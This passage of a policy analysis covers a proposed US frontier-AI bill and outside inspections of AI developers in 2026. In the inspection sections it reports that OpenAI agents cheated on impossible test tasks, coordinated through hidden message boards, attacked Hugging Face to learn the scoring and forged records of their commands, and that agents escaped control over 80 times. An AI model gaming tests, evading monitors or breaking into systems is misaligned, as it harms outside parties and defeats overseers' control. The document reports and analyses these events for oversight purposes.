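The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and can skip the usual notice if the danger is too imminent. A developer that requests a hearing the day after the order arrives should have a decision by day 31. The provisional order then lapses by day 38 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. These deadlines protect the developer against an order that drags on while officials look for evidence.

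The hearing offers less protection. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. A hearing officer can run the hearing, but the Secretary, who issued the order, decides the outcome.

No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary makes a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would lose about $2.5 billion of it if it could sell nothing for 45 days, far more than most fines in this field. The case for delaying review is that the evidence in the first weeks will be thin and technical, and an early stay could let the developer release a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

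The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can cancel the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would mostly ask whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, whereas the tribunal in the Chevron case could decide the facts for itself.

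In return, the bill protects developers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House could no longer hold back a model on that ground without giving written reasons and conditions for lifting the restriction, as it was accused of doing in June 2026. It could still try to cite a different reason, such as export control.

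### Fines and who can collect them

Under the bill, most breaches would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a forty-day breach could bring a fine of up to $40 million. At the rates of detection, appeal and delay in the earlier worked example, a fine of that size would deter about as well as a certain and immediate fine of $8.4 million. Even so, the daily count makes the bill far tougher on long breaches than the state laws appear to be.

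Disobeying an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The imaginary developer takes in about $55 million a day, so it might still profit from selling a banned model. The other sanctions would probably matter more. A court would have to order the company to comply as soon as the Attorney General proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

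The U.S. Attorney General would have to go to court for every fine, so the bill avoids the problem that ended the SEC's in-house fines for fraud in *Jarkesy*. State attorneys general who signed up could also sue for the fines of $1 million a day, which would help if federal officials were unwilling to act. But a pending federal case would block new state cases over the same violations and pause existing ones. A U.S. Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue it, settle cheaply and possibly end the states' claims.

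### Paying the verifier

A developer would choose and pay its IVO. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's funding sources. For the simpler compliance audit, the bill itself forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the result. A developer could still hire someone else the next year, which puts pressure on the IVO or auditor to please it. The reformed audits in Gujarat removed that pressure.

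The market for IVOs would be very small, which would make each IVO more dependent on its clients. If six developers met the higher threshold and three IVOs had two clients each, losing one client would cost an IVO half its income from this work. The threat of losing its licence would counter the pressure to please clients, but the Under Secretary would usually have to discover a failure before revoking it.

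Utah legislators are trying to work out how to prevent such conflicts without expanding government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Making companies pay spares taxpayers the cost, but Congress could also spare them by charging developers a fee and letting the Under Secretary assign and pay the IVOs. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of their federal registration, so this fee would not be new in principle.

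Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that legislators should first decide what an audit measures and against which standard. He has a point, since even an independent auditor can produce a useless report if the standard is vague.

The bill also protects IVOs, but not developers, from most lawsuits. If a catastrophe involved a model that an IVO had assessed, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules would not be liable. Few firms would take the job without some protection, because no verifier could pay for damage on that scale and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the immunity also covers property damage of $1 billion or $2 billion, and even partial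 liability for that damage might make IVOs more careful.

A company can influence its examiners by means other than money. Frontier AI has few experts, and they change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, one of whom has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California emergency services office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A member of the paper's advisory group now works at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the paper before they moved, and people with such experience may be the right ones for an agency or company to hire. A rule that excluded everyone with industry ties might leave no qualified applicants for a licence.

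The Secretary of Commerce could also be too close to the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether holdings in the chip maker Nvidia associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nobody has shown that the holdings affected his decisions, but the bill would give whoever holds his office emergency powers over AI developers.

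### Replacing the state laws

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this was aimed at. State laws on privacy, crime, the protection of minors and government purchasing would mostly be unaffected. SB 813 and AB 1405 might be unaffected too, since they regulate auditors and don't require anything of developers.

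States would lose their powers before the federal duties began. The preemption clause has no separate start date, while developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. They would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its licence, and the Under Secretary would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework rules from that summer, the federal framework rules would apply from July 2028, and the first IVO assessments might not come until 2029.

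The clause also appears to stop states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty covers only frontier models. If so, nobody could require reports from developers below the threshold. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous.

An earlier draft from June would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose even that. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to H.R. 9925, which has no time limit. The June draft also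 protected whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill omits those protections. Auditors who depend on tips from employees would be worse off as a result in states that have no such protections of their own.

Schruers argues that companies need one standard for all fifty states, and that conflicting definitions and duties are especially expensive for small firms. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate uses the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it offers little support for preempting three laws on frontier models. Small firms do not train those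 models, and DLA Piper already calls the three laws an emerging national standard in practice.

The best argument for a single federal law is that a national verifier could examine a developer once, under one set of security rules, with better access than any state now provides. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, agrees that consistency is useful but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

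Trahan has moved towards that position. On 19 November she released an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is known as floor preemption. For example, the bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline. Other comparisons would be harder. Illinois can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which is more than the federal maximum for a one-day breach but less than the maximum for a week-long one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Unless Congress names someone, a judge would probably decide after a lawsuit.

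The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have made developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

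### The new Congress

The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

They will do so in a different Congress, in which Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her changes include floor preemption, expanded incident reporting, and required disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

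A Democratic bill could pass the House easily, but it would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, even if every Democrat voted in favour. A veto is a real possibility because the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" and a floor would let states keep adding requirements. Dropping Obernolte would make Republican votes harder to find.

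Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. On the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would go far. The RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

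## What AI inspectors were allowed to see and publish in 2026

American law gave private auditors no right to examine a frontier developer in 2026, so the developers decided whom to admit and on what terms. The most revealing inspection of the year followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

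*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

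OpenAI first invited the inspectors for two days. In their first draft, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI asked them back for two more days after each draft. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. The wider search mattered because the first one would mostly find agents that had behaved as OpenAI already suspected.

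The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the data was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The inspectors could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

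The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May and kept breaking into its own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the inquiry's scope.

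METR had proposed that investigators also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face inquiry was one of these.

### Using a suspect to examine the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads). If they averaged two million tokens, the whole set contained about two billion words. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 15 years to read it. OpenAI's models could read the same text in under seven minutes at the highest speed the company allowed, 400 million tokens a minute.

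The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could spot-check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an attacking agent had given malicious code a harmless-looking description, and the agent reviewing the transcript did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

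Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying to them, but admitted they might not have noticed if it had lied. A rival company's model might have had different biases, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

Some of the evidence was also false. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, because agents had learned to run one command while appearing to run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out more convincing ones. The agents under investigation had tampered with the record themselves, so the developer, unlike a coal mine operator who gives an inspector a forged logbook, may not have known which entries were wrong.

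### Who edited the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed an explanation of how the main model had been trained and used, which readers would need to judge why the agents behaved as they did.

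To warn readers about this, the investigators began by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said so. Such a statement reveals no company secrets and makes it harder to hide a deletion.

It does not show what investigators leave out on their own. Wijk and colleagues admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Such an admission is unusual, and it supports Bauer-Kahan's claim about how carefully evaluators treat the companies.

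### Two promises and two sets of terms

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord requires outside assessment, but not the employee-like access Altman had promised.

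Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can still publish without permission. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

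OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo published the most detailed terms. The table compares them with Anthropic's terms for METR and those of the Hugging Face inquiry.

| | Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert control |
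| Records | Data supplied by OpenAI | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, data and records |
| Staff | Nine researchers, on request | Employees encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI, with others on request |
| Company can remove | Any non-public information | Customer data, legally privileged information, some details of model design | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
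| Evaluator can explain removals | In wording agreed with OpenAI, plus a general statement | Yes, and can say whether they were justified | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

Apollo will have four months, or about 500 working days across the team, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Four months is long enough to follow up on surprising results, which the Hugging Face team could do only because OpenAI invited it back.

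Transluce has only six weeks to assess OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would last about eight weeks, cover more models and show how test results influence release decisions. That influence is probably the more useful subject for outsiders, because a good test does little if managers ignore the result.

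Goodfire analyses what happens inside models while they learn. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This work is closer to technical consulting than auditing. It could make the models safer, but OpenAI's customers would learn little about whether the company's safety claims are true.

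As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The terms he quotes also do not require OpenAI to correct a problem or delay a model if an assessor finds something alarming. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad finding would at least go to a federal official. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners belong to agencies that can order a bank to change. In its work at Anthropic, METR can publish a warning but must rely on the company or its customers to respond. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

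### What METR asked for

In October, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* set out how METR would like to work with developers. METR would analyse a company's internal incidents and whether training might hide evidence of worse behaviour, test whether the company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and measure how much AI is speeding up the development of new models. METR accepts access and free use of models from companies for such work, but no payment.

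OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can examine versions of the model saved during the run, records of what the agents did and alerts from OpenAI's monitors, and can choose what to investigate within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

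Studying one training run in depth could reveal how bad behaviour starts, which the Hugging Face team was not allowed to investigate. It is less likely to show how often agents have escaped control elsewhere in the company. For that, METR would need a list of incidents and a way to check that the list was complete.

Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The European Commission can demand such access, but METR has to negotiate for it.

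In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that can describe such differences. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest means continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Most of the November assessments look closest to the lowest level, since OpenAI sets their boundaries and helps choose what assessors see. METR's team at Anthropic is in a stronger position because it can look beyond a single agreed question, but it still depends on Anthropic's records being genuine.

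### How much access a test needs

An auditor who can see less of a model can sometimes make up for it with more tests or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured these trade-offs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model's internal activity it could access, then compared combinations that gave equally good results.

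The first task was to estimate whether a model treats two groups differently. Asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped most, and seeing inside the model mattered less. The second task was to detect a developer that answers an auditor's question with the model's response to some other input. Internal access was decisive for this task. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer produced most of the improvement, and access to further layers did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not encountered in training.

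Developers and auditors could both use these results when negotiating access. A developer that refuses to share a model's internal workings could offer many more test queries instead, and for some questions the audit would be just as good. But if the auditor suspects that the developer is manipulating the answers, extra queries through the same channel are a poor substitute. Two of the three experiments used small, simple models, so the exact trade-offs between queries and internal access probably do not apply to frontier systems. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs, documents or employees, though their method could be extended to cover it. Such access would be more useful for finding out whether someone had switched off the imaginary developer's monitor.

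### The dispute over editorial control

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send questions to a model may be able to copy some of its abilities, extract training data or find ways around its safeguards. OpenAI said its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

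Critics object most to OpenAI's control over conversations. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks only two of them can talk to employees at all, and says such interviews "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also lists protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside testing.

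OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to interview people who are not on the list. That helps assessors who already know whom to ask for, but not an engineer who wants to report a problem without telling the company first, as the workers at the Earby mill did.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers shortly before the announcement, ostensibly over how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. The researchers may resent their dismissal, and OpenAI may have had valid reasons. But other employees could easily conclude that talking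 to assessors is risky, even when the rules allow it.

Security justifies some of these restrictions better than others. Removing trade secrets before publication is easy to defend. Letting the company choose which employees talk to assessors protects fewer secrets, because the assessors work inside the company and have already promised confidentiality. It does reduce the risk that an employee will reveal something unrelated to the assessment, but a rule against discussing certain projects would reduce the same risk without letting managers know which employees had come forward.

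Apollo's rule on conversations is easier to defend, since employees can be mistaken and a rumour can do a company lasting damage. The main problem is that OpenAI decides whether to confirm the story. An outside arbitrator could review the evidence and decide whether the assessor may publish it. Both sides would have to trust the arbitrator with secrets, and neither company has announced such an arrangement.

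Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, finds the METR agreement extremely narrow but considers all four collaborations a reasonable first step. Anthropic had published much broader terms a month earlier, so the lack of common standards that OpenAI cites does not explain why OpenAI offered less.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

A state does not have to accept such terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI subpoenas about its loss-of-control incidents and sued the company in November, the same week OpenAI announced the four assessors. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains the state's allegations.

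Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company allegedly refused to give details of every incident it knew about. He says it did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By Bonta's account, OpenAI said it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, which he cites as evidence of inadequate monitoring.

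If the allegations are true, three invited researchers got far more evidence than a state with legal powers. OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts in under three weeks. OpenAI could control what they published, and they had agreed not to judge its safeguards, whereas anything it gave the state might be used against it in court. Accident investigators separate their work from questions of blame for much the same reason. But Bonta's office learned of the 80 incidents, while the researchers were not allowed to ask whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern.

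If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, California's attorney general can ask a judge to order it to do so, and can have it held in contempt if it still refuses. If the attorney general sues, the office can also question employees under oath and demand internal documents. OpenAI can object on grounds such as legal privilege, and can ask the judge to keep trade secrets out of the public record. A judge would decide those disputes, whereas OpenAI itself decides similar disputes with the assessors it hires.

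The state bases its case on two old and general laws. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second lets public officials act against a public nuisance, something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The nuisance here would be the continuing danger to anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. OpenAI could argue that no nuisance remains because the attacks are over and it has since improved its safeguards.

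California's AI law, SB 53, was less useful. Goyal and colleagues explain that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger its reporting duty because the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves out model behaviour during an evaluation. A developer therefore does not have to tell the state if its agent breaks into another company's systems during a test.

The business practices law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in that much about every five minutes. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading statements about pelvic implants. If a court found that OpenAI had misled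 a million customers and counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The orders could matter more than the penalties. The state wants an injunction, which could require better monitoring or forbid certain tests, and an abatement order, which would make a company remove a nuisance or pay for its removal. Paint manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. Breaking an injunction under the business practices law carries a further penalty of at most $6,000 a day, so enforcement would depend mainly on a judge's power to punish contempt.

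### What the first inspections can show

Outside evaluators published unwelcome findings in 2026. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had discovered several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and judged that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic still gave METR much wider access five months later.

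Evaluators can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its work on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, and notes that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. Gujarat's auditors rarely had that freedom, because a plant needed a report every year and could hire another auditor. An AI law that requires an audit should let the auditor report that the evidence was insufficient, and should specify what the developer must do next.

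It is much harder to know what evaluators did not publish. METR (2026) noted in June that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before release. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and find a serious problem in four, and companies block two of those four reports. The public would then see eight reports, of which two (25%) describe a serious problem, when the true rate is 40%. If companies had to announce every assessment when it started, readers would notice the two missing reports and could correct for them.

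METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. Other developers did not take part, and they may well have more to hide or less money for safety. Most of what the public knows about access comes from announcements by the companies and the evaluators, who both have reasons to describe their work as deep and independent.

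The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms still shows that broad access is practical for at least one frontier developer. It is not yet clear whether broad access leads to better findings. If Apollo began in November, it will finish around March 2027, and until then nobody can compare its results with METR's. Even then, the comparison will be limited because the two teams will have studied different models and asked different questions.
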